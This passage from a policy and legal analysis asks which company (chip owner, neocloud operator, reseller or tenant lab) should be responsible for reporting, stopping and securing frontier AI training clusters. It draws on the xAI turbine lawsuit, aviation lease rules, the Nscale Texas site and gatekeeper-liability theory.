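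xAI used the power, but using power does not by itself make a company responsible for the plant that generates it. The NAACP therefore argues that xAI is an operator in its own right, in words that closely follow *Bestfoods*: xAI was involved in "managing, directing, or conducting operations and decision-making related to pollution". Its main evidence is the role of Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, who told the state's environmental regulator about "our plans" for the site and presented himself as a representative of xAI.

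Mayo was also authorised to sign documents for MZX Tech. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court noted that courts generally presume a person with positions at both a parent and its subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. xAI could rely on that presumption, while the NAACP can point to how Mayo described himself. A neocloud executive who signs reports for a chip-owning subsidiary would raise the same issue.

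So far the court has dealt mainly with whether the turbines needed permits. The state regulator had said they did not, because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The NAACP replied that workers had set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to permanent gas and electricity lines.

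On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which cites CNBC. She also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling does not establish that either company broke the law, and the NAACP must still prove its allegation that xAI is an operator.

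Mississippi's regulator planned to issue a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven to xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, not to xAI itself. Opponents have appealed, according to People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026). With a permit in the subsidiary's name, the regulator knows who must comply. But if only the subsidiary were responsible, xAI could use a new one for its next site, and penalties against the old one would do little to change xAI's behavior. The NAACP alleges that xAI and another subsidiary had already run turbines without permits in Memphis.

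### What carries over to computing

AI laws could adopt the FAA's requirement to name the operator in writing. A lease of an aircraft weighing more than 12,500 pounds must end with a clause in large print that identifies the party with operational control, and that party must sign it. The lessee must send a copy to the FAA within 24 hours of signing and notify a local FAA office at least 48 hours before the first flight. A similar clause in the contract for an AI cluster could state who runs the operating systems, who patches the firmware and who can shut the machines down. As with aircraft, the regulator would need the power to disregard the clause if the parties worked differently in practice.

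The separation of tasks in *Bestfoods* would also suit AI clusters, because a cluster poses several dangers and different companies manage them. Lease accounting is useful mainly because it distinguishes directing an asset's use from maintaining it. Its timetable would be a problem, though, because a company reassesses whether a contract contains a lease only when the terms change. The tenant and the neocloud could therefore exchange most of their daily work without triggering a reassessment.

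Checking who controls a cluster would be much harder than checking who flies an aircraft. An FAA inspector can ask two pilots before take-off who employs them. The engineers who run a cluster may be in another country, and nothing in D's building shows whether they work for N or T. A regulator would need records of who held administrator accounts and when they used them, and some assurance that neither company had altered those records.

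Control can also pass in minutes. Suppose that T runs the cluster under the hardware contract, and a fault stops a training run overnight. T gives N's engineers administrator access to fix it, then withdraws the access a few hours later. During that time, N could read T's files or change T's software. This is like changing an aircraft's crew in mid-flight. Requiring 48 hours' notice of every such change would be impractical, but exempting all of them would let a company hand over control permanently by describing the change as a repair.

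Aircraft also have one pilot in command on each flight, whereas two companies can have deep access to a server at the same time. T may control the operating system while N controls the firmware beneath it, and either could defeat the other's security. A law that recognized only one operator would leave the other company's access uncovered.

Courts in pollution cases also have more time to decide who is responsible. Investigators found thousands of leaking drums at the Muskegon plant, and the courts could spend years deciding who should pay to remove them. The government sued in 1989 and was still arguing about the meaning of "operator" in 1998. But officials who need to stop a dangerous training run must know that same day whom to call.

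## Who is bound when leases and resales are stacked?

The right company to call is harder to find when a reseller stands between the neocloud and the lab. In the variant of the sample cluster with a reseller, the large cloud company H rents all the chips from N and supplies them to T. N's customer is then H, so N can fully meet a duty to know its customer without learning that a frontier lab uses the cluster.

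A large share of the business involves chains like this. Microsoft, which also sells computing, accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Measured AI.

### The duty to identify the user

Each company in the chain normally identifies the company that pays it. D leases to N, N has a contract with H, and H has one with T. Even if all three suppliers keep perfect records, T's name appears only in H's. An official starting from the building would have to ask D about N, N about H, and H about T.

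N might guess who the user is, because T's engineers would probably want to talk to N's technicians about failed servers, and N's network records show the addresses from which people administer the machines. But H could handle every fault report itself and route T's connections through its own network, so that N saw only H. H has a commercial reason to do this, because N could offer T the same chips without H's margin. Neoclouds do sell to labs directly. Nscale, which supplies Microsoft, also signed a $45 billion computing agreement with Anthropic in August 2026, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (2026). An identity check would give Nscale the lab's name under the Anthropic contract, but only Microsoft's name under the Microsoft contract.

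Whether H has any duty of its own depends on whether the law binds those who offer computing or those who operate the cluster. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered H because H offers computing. California's SB 1047 would have bound whoever operates a cluster. N would therefore have had to assess whether its customer, H, intended to train a large model, and could truthfully have recorded that H did not. H could have argued that it operated nothing, since N's engineers kept the machines running. If a court had agreed, nobody would have had to identify T.

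### The duty to stop a run

Suppose an official has the power to halt a training run and T ignores the order. The official could turn to N, but N's contracts mention only H, so N could not tell from an order naming T which machines to switch off. N would have to ask H which ones T was using. In this variant, T is using all of them. If H had divided the cluster among three customers, N might switch off the wrong servers.

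H knows which machines T has, but may be unable to stop them. If H runs its own management software on the servers, it can suspend T's account. If it only passes on N's bare-metal servers, it has to ask N to act. Unlike N, H can also keep T off the rest of H's cloud. Otherwise T could load its saved progress onto H's machines in another data centre and carry on.

Notice periods in the contracts could slow this down. If N had to give H 24 hours' notice before suspending service, and H then had to give T another 24, the cluster could complete about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in those 48 hours, or 9% of a run of 10²⁶. Each contract also creates its own claim for damages. A statute that protected N for obeying a stop order would not necessarily protect H, which would be failing to supply T because N had suspended service.

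### Nscale's Texas site

Nscale's site in Ward County shows how many companies a real chain can involve. The landlord is Ionic Digital, a company formed in 2024 to take over the bitcoin mines of the bankrupt lender Celsius. Ionic Digital's *Form S-1* (2026), filed to list its shares, sets out the main terms of the lease. An Nscale subsidiary, Nscale Ward County LLC, took the site in October 2025 on a triple-net lease until January 2037. The lease covers 234 MW and is worth about $1.95 billion in rent. Nscale must also take another 89 MW if Ionic Digital can get the power. Nscale is converting the mine into a data centre, and Ionic Digital has little left to do beyond managing substation maintenance, at Nscale's expense.

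Nscale (2025) announced that the site would hold about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and start serving Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2026, Nscale closed a secured loan of up to $1.85 billion through a different subsidiary, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC, mainly to pay for chips and related equipment (Nscale, 2026). That subsidiary probably owns the chips, though the loan announcement does not name their owner.

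Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of rent for the first five "lease years". The first lease year lasts 18 months, so Nvidia's guarantee runs until the end of January 2032. Nscale's parent company guarantees the rent after that. Measured AI reports that Nvidia gave the guarantee in connection with buying $60 million of Nscale warrants, which are rights to buy shares.

The lease also gives a step-in right to Nscale's "anchor customer", which is not a party to the lease. If Nscale becomes insolvent, the customer has 30 days to choose to take over the lease for the rest of its term. Ionic Digital does not name the customer in its account of the right, but Measured AI identifies it as Microsoft, which fits everything else known about the site.

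| Role | Company |
|---|---|
| Owner of the land | Ionic Digital |
| Tenant of the site | Nscale Ward County LLC |
| Borrower for the chips, and probably their owner | Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC |
| Guarantor of the rent | Nvidia until January 2032, then Nscale's parent |
| Customer | Microsoft |
| Final user | Not announced |

The last row is the relevant one for a frontier AI law. A Microsoft executive described the wider deal with Nscale as infrastructure "for our customers", but neither company has said publicly which customers will use the Texas machines, or whether Microsoft will keep them for its own work.

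The users may also change well before the lease ends. Nscale's contracts with Microsoft across all sites provide for payments of up to $43.8 billion through December 2033, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Unless the companies extend them, Nscale will need another customer in Texas for the last three years of the lease. It may get one sooner. EconoTimes relays a Reuters report that Microsoft turned down an option on a further 700 MW there and that Nscale was discussing the unused capacity with several large customers. Ionic Digital mentioned a Microsoft option in June, but on November 5 Nscale withdrew a sentence about a 700 MW option from its own 2025 announcement, calling it incorrect. With a second large customer, the site would no longer have a single user.

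### What an insolvency would change

If Nvidia has to pay the rent under its guarantee, it does not become a tenant, and nothing in the guarantee gives its staff control of the building. By contrast, if Microsoft uses its step-in right, it becomes the tenant under a triple-net lease and takes on the maintenance of the site. Microsoft would then probably replace Nscale as the operator under a "greatest authority" test like Singapore's.

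But Microsoft would be taking over only a lease of the site. The chips would still belong to an Nscale company whose lenders had a claim on its assets. One insolvency could therefore leave Microsoft in control of the building and the lenders in control of the chips inside it. Somebody would also have to employ the engineers. Microsoft and the lenders would presumably reach a deal quickly, because neither the building nor the chips earn much without the other, but a regulator could not know its terms in advance.

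The tenant's identity might also be unclear for some time. Microsoft has 30 days to decide. US bankruptcy law also generally prevents a company from losing a lease under a contract just because it has become insolvent, so Microsoft might have to go to court before it could use its right. In the meantime the bankrupt company, or a trustee appointed to run it, must still obey the law of the state where its property is. The duties would continue, but they might fall to accountants with no experience of running a cluster.

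Lenders could take control of the sample cluster even less visibly. If N defaults and they use their pledge to take over S, S remains the same legal person with the same name and title to the chips, so any licence or registration in its name would look unchanged. The new owners might then replace N with another neocloud. A law that bound the chip owner would still bind S, though under new control, while a law that bound the operator would bind the new neocloud from the moment its engineers took over.

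Lenders would also want to know whether they would be bound if they foreclosed on a cluster. US pollution law protects a lender from liability if it forecloses on a polluted site and tries to sell it, but none of the AI laws and proposals discussed so far has an equivalent. Without one, a bank might refuse to take over a cluster, or might switch it off until it found a buyer.

Leases can change hands without any crisis. Applied Digital, one of CoreWeave's landlords, has disclosed an assignment agreement and new guaranties for the leases of two data centres, as part of transactions connected with CoreWeave's refinancing. It judged the changes favourable to its bondholders because of the improved credit ratings and extra financial support. Those are the right criteria for bondholders, but a regulator cannot tell from a credit rating who can patch a server or stop a job. The parties to a refinancing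 have no reason to consider that question, so an AI law would need its own notice requirement, with a deadline measured in hours for changes of operator.

### Binding every link

Lawmakers could give every seller of computing in a chain the same duty towards its own customer. Commerce's 2024 proposal took this approach by treating American resellers as providers, so N would have checked H, and H would have checked T.

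Most American rules don't apply to foreign resellers, so Commerce proposed to make their American suppliers responsible for their compliance. If H were a Norwegian company, N would have had to ensure that H ran its own customer identification program, give Commerce a copy of the program on request, and stop dealing with H if it failed to comply. H would have reported any foreign customer's large training runs to N, and N would have passed them on to Commerce.

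The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), a trade group, argued that Commerce had badly underestimated the cost of identity checks. Commerce assumed that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The group cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which a single review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. The difference in cost would matter a great deal to a web host with 50,000 small customers, but it hardly matters on the sample cluster, where checking N, H and T at the highest price would cost $13,500, about what the cluster earns in five minutes at $3 per chip-hour. The delay could be more serious, but companies take months to negotiate contracts of this size anyway.

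The group's objection about information is stronger. The group argued that Commerce's definition of a provider "Ignores Market Realities on Customer Information Access". An upstream provider has no contract with the final customer and often cannot learn anything about it. N could read the Norwegian company's written program, but it could not tell whether H's staff had checked T's documents unless H opened its files to N, a competitor. The coalition suggested that providers should at least be able to rely on customers' certificates about their AI models. This would make the duty manageable, but N would be passing H's claims to the government with no evidence of its own.

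American resellers avoid this problem because H has its own duty and N need not look past H. But nobody has records of the whole chain, so Commerce would have had to combine N's and H's records to connect T with the building where it trains.

A rule that binds every link in a wholly American chain would probably also need a new statute. The i2Coalition doubted that emergency powers allow Commerce to regulate transactions entirely among US persons. In the usual form of the sample cluster, N, H and T would all be US persons.

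### Looking through to the final user

A law could instead require N to find out who finally uses the machines, however many companies stand in between. The November 2026 export rule similarly counts indirect access by Chinese-headquartered companies. Commerce's 2024 proposal traced companies to the individuals who owned them, but that would not have revealed T, because T does not own H.

This approach puts the most useful name in the records of the company that can switch off the servers. N has to rely on H for that name, and the objection about access to customer data applies in full. A lawmaker could reduce H's fear of losing business by letting H send T's name directly to the regulator and give N only a reference number. N could then match a stop order to the right servers without learning who was using them.

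It is also hard to say where the chain ends. T sells access to its models, so thousands of other companies use the chips indirectly, and some of those build products for their own users. A workable rule needs a stopping point, and one option is the "not predefined" software condition in the American definition of infrastructure as a service, which would usually end the chain with T. The rule would also need a minimum size, because if H split the cluster among 5,000 customers with ten chips each, identifying them all to N would achieve very little.

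The hardest choice is what should happen when N gets the answer wrong. If N is liable only for what it knows, it has a reason not to ask many questions, but if it is liable regardless, it can be punished for H's lies. The answer can also go out of date. H might move T to another site in the eighth month and give the machines to a different lab, and N would not find out unless H had a duty to report the change.

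### One registered company for each cluster

The third approach is a register that lists, for every cluster above a set size, one company that has agreed to take responsibility for it and a phone number staffed day and night. Executive Order 14110's cluster reports came close to this, but the order did not require S and N to choose a single contact.

A register would be cheap to run, since few companies can afford clusters of this size, and officials would not have to work their way along the chain in an emergency. The registered company would pay most of the cost. Whichever company it was, it would need something from another company. N would need T's name from H, and H would need N's promise to switch off servers on request. The registered company would have to negotiate for these rights in its contracts, and the other parties could charge for them or refuse. A register would therefore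 work much better if the law also required every other company in the chain to answer the registered company's questions and carry out its lawful instructions.

The most obvious way to abuse a register is to put forward a company with no staff and no money, such as S. Regulators could require the registered company to have engineers on duty and administrator access to the machines, and could hold its parent responsible for penalties. They would also have to prevent the other companies from ignoring problems because they aren't the registered company. If H were registered and N noticed a theft of model weights, N should still have to report it.

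Registers also go out of date. If Microsoft stepped into the Texas lease, the entry might still name Nscale until someone updated it. And the law would have to define what counts as one cluster. H could link N's building to another neocloud's over a fast network and supply them to T as a single system. Two registered companies would then each be responsible for half of a training run.

### What contracts can do

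Whichever design a legislature chose, the companies would use contracts to obtain the information and powers that the law did not give them. They already do this for other risks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that a data centre contract define what each party must do, who bears each risk and what happens if a key assumption proves wrong. It also advises that termination rights and liability terms allow for changing legal requirements. A new AI law could take effect in the third year of a five-year contract. If the contract did not provide for this, N might have a legal duty to monitor the cluster but no right to install the monitoring software.

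The basic tool for a chain is a pass-down clause. N's contract would require H to include certain terms in its own contract with T, such as a duty to declare large training runs and to accept suspension when an authority orders it. N could also ask for notice before H changed the final user. The clause alone would not give N a contract with T, so if T broke the terms, N would normally have to pursue H, unless T had signed a separate agreement with N or H's contract with T gave N the right to enforce it.

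Audit rights would let N inspect H's customer records or send an independent auditor, which H might find more acceptable. An auditor who comes once a year can find out whether H checks its customers but can't help with a run that is about to start.

Most cloud companies also have acceptable-use terms, which list what customers may not do. N could ban unreported training runs above a certain size and reserve the right to cut off anyone who broke the ban. On bare metal N would seldom see a breach, and it might hesitate to act on one for fear of losing the customer. Ionic Digital's lease with Nscale, for example, includes promises about legal compliance, and Ionic Digital can end the lease if Nscale fails to comply with the terms. But Nscale is its only data centre customer, and the full annual rent of $182.5 million is more than Ionic Digital's total revenue in 2025, so Ionic Digital has a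 strong reason to tolerate breaches rather than evict Nscale.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. H might promise to repay any fine that N incurs because of T's conduct, which would give H a financial reason to choose its customers carefully. The promise's value depends on H's ability to pay, and the same promise from S would be worth little. Courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a criminal penalty or for deliberate wrongdoing.

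Even a sound indemnity does not transfer a statutory duty. Under an express provision of the US Superfund law on polluted sites, an owner or operator cannot transfer its liability by contract, though it may arrange for someone else to bear the cost. If AI laws followed the same rule, a regulator could fine N, suspend its licence or prosecute its managers regardless of its contract with H. H's payment would cover the fine, but it would not restore a suspended licence or supply the report on T's training run that N had failed to make.

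## Which party should carry which duty?

Companies can share the costs by contract, but a legislature still has to decide which of them has each duty. It could choose the chip owner, the cluster operator or the tenant, or divide the duties among them. Two theories from the economics of law bear on the choice. One is about which party can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and the other is about when one company should have to police another.

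### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when any one of several parties could prevent an accident, the law should hold liable the one that could do so at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, connect this to the economist Ronald Coase's work. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange for whoever could take the precaution most cheaply to do so, regardless of which party the law held liable. The law's choice matters because bargaining before an accident is often too expensive.

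Suppose that there is a 1% chance each year that a hacker steals T's model weights through a flaw in the servers' firmware, causing $2 billion of harm. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that T releases a dangerous model because nobody tested it properly, with the same expected loss. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the yearly cost to each party of preventing each harm:

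| Party | Preventing the theft | Preventing the release |
|---|---|---|
| S, chip owner | $9 million, to hire engineers | $30 million, to hire engineers and testers |
| N, cluster operator | $1 million, to patch the firmware | $15 million, to build a testing team |
| T, tenant | $6 million, to put its own staff on site | $2 million, to extend its existing tests |

N is the cheapest cost avoider for the theft and T for the release. If the law made T liable for the theft, T might spend $6 million on something N could do for $1 million. But T and N already have a contract, so T would probably pay N to patch the firmware. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a review of research on when one party should answer for another, similarly reports that it makes little difference which party is liable if both can pay for the harm and can negotiate cheaply.

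The outcome changes a lot if the liable party can't pay. Suppose the law made S liable for the theft, and S had only $10 million that its lenders could not claim first. S could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $100,000 a year (1% of $10 million). It would not pay N $1 million to patch the firmware, even though the patch would prevent $20 million of expected harm. T would have the same problem if its model could do more damage than T is worth. For harms that large, the threat of paying damages afterwards is too weak, so the law has to require particular precautions in advance.

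The theory also requires estimates of cost and probability, and nobody has reliable ones for frontier AI. It is still useful for ranking the parties, because N can clearly patch firmware more cheaply than T can, whatever the exact figures.

### The case for the chip owner

Ownership is easy to register because each chip has a serial number and one owner, who can stay the same while neoclouds and tenants change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for chip makers and sellers to report transfers of AI chips, so that governments could track the chips from the factory to their users, including cloud companies. A registry built from these reports would show that S had received 50,000 chips, and S would have to report any sale.

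Location checks could show whether the registry was still accurate. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. These checks could reveal that a chip had left Norway, but probably not that someone had moved it to the building next door. A chip that doesn't reply might be stolen, broken or switched off. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed location checks for exported advanced chips.

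These are good tools against smuggling, but S is a poor choice to operate them because it has no staff. N would have to keep the chips responding to the checks, and D would have to let inspectors into the building. Even a perfect registry would show only that the chips were where they should be, not who was using them or for what.

A legislature could make N legally responsible for S. Kraakman explains that the law often makes an employer liable for its employees because the employees can't pay for serious harm and the employer can supervise them. N controls S, which is a similar reason to hold N responsible. But if N has to do the work and pay the penalties, the law might as well place the duties on N directly, except for the duty to register who owns the chips.

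### The case for the tenant

The tenant decides what to train, knows most about the model and profits from it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, cites several studies that found developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. A duty on the tenant would also apply whichever cluster it used, and wouldn't depend on whether the neocloud's service counted as a cloud.

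*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that AI companies notify the government before a frontier training run and share the results of safety tests. Only the tenant could reliably do either. The paper also suggests giving the newest chips only to companies that accept oversight. The tenant rents its chips, so this would affect it only if the condition also covered rentals.

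The main objection is that T would be policing itself. It would have to report the facts most likely to delay its own model, and it might be racing a competitor. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies have a growing incentive to obscure what they report. The objection is serious, but drug companies also test their own products, and regulators rely on the results because they can inspect the records and punish fraud. A regulator could rely on T in the same way if it had some evidence that did not come from T.

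T also can't control everything that might go wrong. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. For example, T could be punished for D's broken lock.

### The cluster operator as a gatekeeper

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies check users' identities, keep logs, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing to unverified users. Regulators would inspect the companies' records.

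The law professor Reinier Kraakman called this kind of arrangement gatekeeper liability. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he defined it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Airlines, for instance, must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. N meets some of them better than others:

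- **Ordinary penalties do not deter serious misconduct.** This is likely if a lab expects to escape detection, or if the harm could exceed what the lab is worth. It is less clear for a well-known lab that has declared itself and wants to keep its customers.
- **The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act.** N earns about $1.3 billion a year from T at $3 per chip-hour, and gains nothing by refusing a dangerous run. It has more reason to prevent theft, which could drive customers away.
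- **The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".** N could seriously delay a training run, but it has little hold over a finished model that also runs elsewhere. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through cloud companies partly obsolete.
- **The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.** N can cheaply keep network records that show how many chips worked together, but on bare metal it can't judge the model.

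Kraakman also weighed the harm that liability can do to innocent third parties. A neocloud facing large fines might turn away small or foreign labs instead of paying to investigate them, as some banks have done with customers they considered risky.

According to Zittrain, Kraakman distinguished three roles. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone closely supervises a client over time. N could act as a whistleblower by reporting large undeclared runs, and as a bouncer by refusing labs that lack a required registration. It would be a poor chaperone, because it would learn little about T's models from five years of repairing T's servers.

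Even the simpler roles are difficult for N because it depends on income from T. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on their clients as a well-known flaw of gatekeeper schemes. An accounting firm usually has other clients, but T is N's only customer on the sample cluster. If N switched T off for a week and T stopped paying, N would lose about $25 million, which it needs to repay S's loan.

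A badly designed duty could also discourage N from monitoring. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s about messages that users had posted online. One court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, with little responsibility for the content, because it believed CompuServe did not screen posts. Another treated Prodigy like a publisher because it did screen posts, and acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision. If N were liable for whatever its telemetry revealed, it would have a similar reason to collect less. Kraakman describes research on the same problem inside companies, and suggests making them liable when they fail to take reasonable steps to monitor. The law could similarly specify which records N must keep and penalise it for not keeping them.

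Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator and give them immunity if they did so in good faith. Such a duty would suit N, which could report a suspicious run without deciding whether it was dangerous. Tuch explains that broad immunity may lead gatekeepers to stop making other checks once they have reported, while narrow immunity may leave them with extra work and little protection. A sensible compromise would protect N from T's lawsuits over an honest report or an official stop order, but not from liability for its own unpatched firmware.

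### The case for sharing duties

If several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to invest in prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this point from the economics of accident law. The point applies well to protecting model weights, because D controls the doors, N the firmware and T its own accounts, and carelessness by any one of them could be enough for a thief to steal the weights.

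But companies that share responsibility may each rely on the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that N could spend $1 million on a precaution that would reduce the expected loss from theft by $1.5 million. If N bore the whole loss, it would take the precaution. If N and T each bore half of any loss, N would save only $750,000, so it would not take the precaution. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that a fixed division of losses generally has this effect, because each party pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit.

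Giving each company its own standard works better. The tenant would have to protect its accounts, and the neocloud would have to patch the firmware. If only one of them failed to meet its standard, that company would bear the whole loss, so the neocloud could no longer save money by leaving the problem to the tenant.

Separate standards can still leave gaps between them. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch finds such gaps in American securities law, which divides the work of preventing fraud among lawyers, bankers and accountants. He recommends reforms that would make these gatekeepers cooperate. In his 2017 work, he adds that gatekeepers may suspect nothing until they combine what they know. On the sample cluster, D might see a contractor leave at 3 a.m. with a box, N might see a server go offline, and T might notice a strange login. Each event has an innocent explanation, and only someone who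 knew about all three would suspect a theft.

### Five difficult cases

The four options are easier to compare when applied to the same problems. Each of the first three options gives one company all the duties. Under the shared option, T declares large runs and tests its models, N keeps records and carries out stop orders, D secures the building, and S registers its chips.

In the first case, T trains a model above the legal threshold and tells nobody. An owner rule would reveal 50,000 chips but not the run. A tenant rule would fail unless somebody inside the lab reported it. An operator rule could work if, unlike California's SB 1047, it required N to report large runs without being asked. The shared option works best because officials could also check N's report against T's declarations. T could still make detection harder by spreading the run across several neoclouds.

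The lab, T, might instead refuse an order to halt a run. Placing the duty on the tenant would then fail, although officials could punish T afterwards. Placing it on the chip owner would be too slow, while N could act quickly if the law protected it from T's lawsuits. If N and D shared the duty to stop the run, each might wait for the other, so the law should name N first and D as the backup.

Next, suppose that a thief steals model weights through the facility. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that foreign adversaries may attack a data centre through its cooling systems and building-management software. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled their stock. A similar attack on D could overheat the servers, and if D's control system were connected to N's network, the attackers might also reach the weights.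 N can protect its servers but doesn't run D's control system. T can encrypt stored weights, but the chips must decrypt them to run the model. All three companies therefore need duties, and one of them must be responsible for the connection between D's system and N's. WilmerHale advises developers to allocate security obligations by contract, which would help settle in advance who that is.

A rule that places the duties on the chip owner fails almost completely when the owner has no employees. The other options still work, provided that the neocloud can't pass its own duties to the owner by naming the owner as the supplier in the tenant's contract. If the duties were shared, the neocloud would have to keep the chip register on the owner's behalf.

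In the last case, the lab takes over running the cluster midway through its contract. In the third year, T hires N's engineers and maintains the servers itself. The owner and tenant rules are unaffected, since neither depended on N. The operator rule now binds T, so no outside company keeps records or can stop a run from within the cluster. Heim and colleagues argue that a lab should not escape the rules for compute providers by describing its use as internal. Applying those rules would keep T's duties in force, but T would be checking itself. The shared option has the same weakness unless an independent company keeps the records and can disconnect the servers.

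| Case | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | Fails | Probably works, if N must report unasked | Fails unless an insider talks | Works best, because officials can compare reports |
| Refused halt order | Too slow | Works | Fails | Works if the law says who acts first |
| Theft through the facility | Fails | Works in part | Works in part | Works if one company is responsible for the connections |
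| Chip owner without employees | Fails | Works, unless N can pass its duties to S | Works | Works if N does S's tasks |
| Lab takes over operation | Unaffected, but still tells officials little | Loses the outside check | Unaffected, but still self-policing | Loses part of the outside check |

### An illustrative definition

The shared option does best in most of these cases, but it depends on a clear rule for identifying the operator. The following definition is the author's own illustration and does not come from any statute or bill:

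The regulator should presume that the responsible operator of a large cluster is the company that directs the people who maintain and can disconnect its servers. A "large cluster" should include all linked chips above the size threshold that serve one user, whoever owns them. The company should stay responsible until it proves that another company, independent of the user, now directs those people, has the staff and money to perform the operator's duties, and has accepted those duties in a notice to the regulator. If the responsible operator fails to perform a duty, its parent company should have to perform it. If both fail to carry out a stop order, the facility operator should have to cut the power when the regulator orders it to. The user should keep its own duties throughout.

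The phrase "directs the people" defeats a contract that names a false operator, like the sham leases that aviation regulators disregard. N would remain responsible if it hired the technicians through a staffing agency but still gave them their orders. The phrase "maintain its servers and can disconnect them" stops N from claiming that installing the software makes T the operator. It also excludes a repair firm that only replaces broken fans and has no authority to take servers off the network.

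"Stays responsible until" prevents a gap in responsibility during a handover. Without those words, N could withdraw during an emergency and leave officials to work out who had replaced it. "Proving" puts the burden of proof on N because N has the staffing records and access logs, so N remains responsible if the records are unclear.

The requirement that the operator be "independent of the user" covers the case where a lab takes over the cluster. Neither T nor its subsidiary could replace N as the responsible operator. N would therefore want to make sure it could still disconnect the servers, or find an independent company to take on the duties, before it let T's engineers in. This is a heavy burden on N, and a real statute would need a way for N to give up its duties if it sold the whole cluster to T.

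The "staff and money" requirement prevents N from nominating S. Without the "accepted them in a notice" requirement, a company might learn only after an accident that somebody had named it as the operator.

The duty on the parent company is meant to stop a neocloud from putting each cluster into a subsidiary with few assets. Lenders who took over that subsidiary would become its parent, so they would probably need a temporary exemption like the one in pollution law. The duty on the facility operator is a backup in case N and its parent both refuse to act. D would only have to obey the order, not judge whether a run was dangerous. There is no backup if N also runs the building.

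The phrase "whoever owns them" stops N from dividing the 50,000 chips among many special-purpose companies to keep each one below the threshold. Because "the user keeps its own duties", T can't skip its safety tests or declarations on the ground that N is the responsible operator.

Like SB 1047, the definition would put no outside check on a lab that built and ran its own cluster from the start, because the lab would be the responsible operator. A legislature that wanted an independent company to be able to disconnect those servers would have to require that separately.
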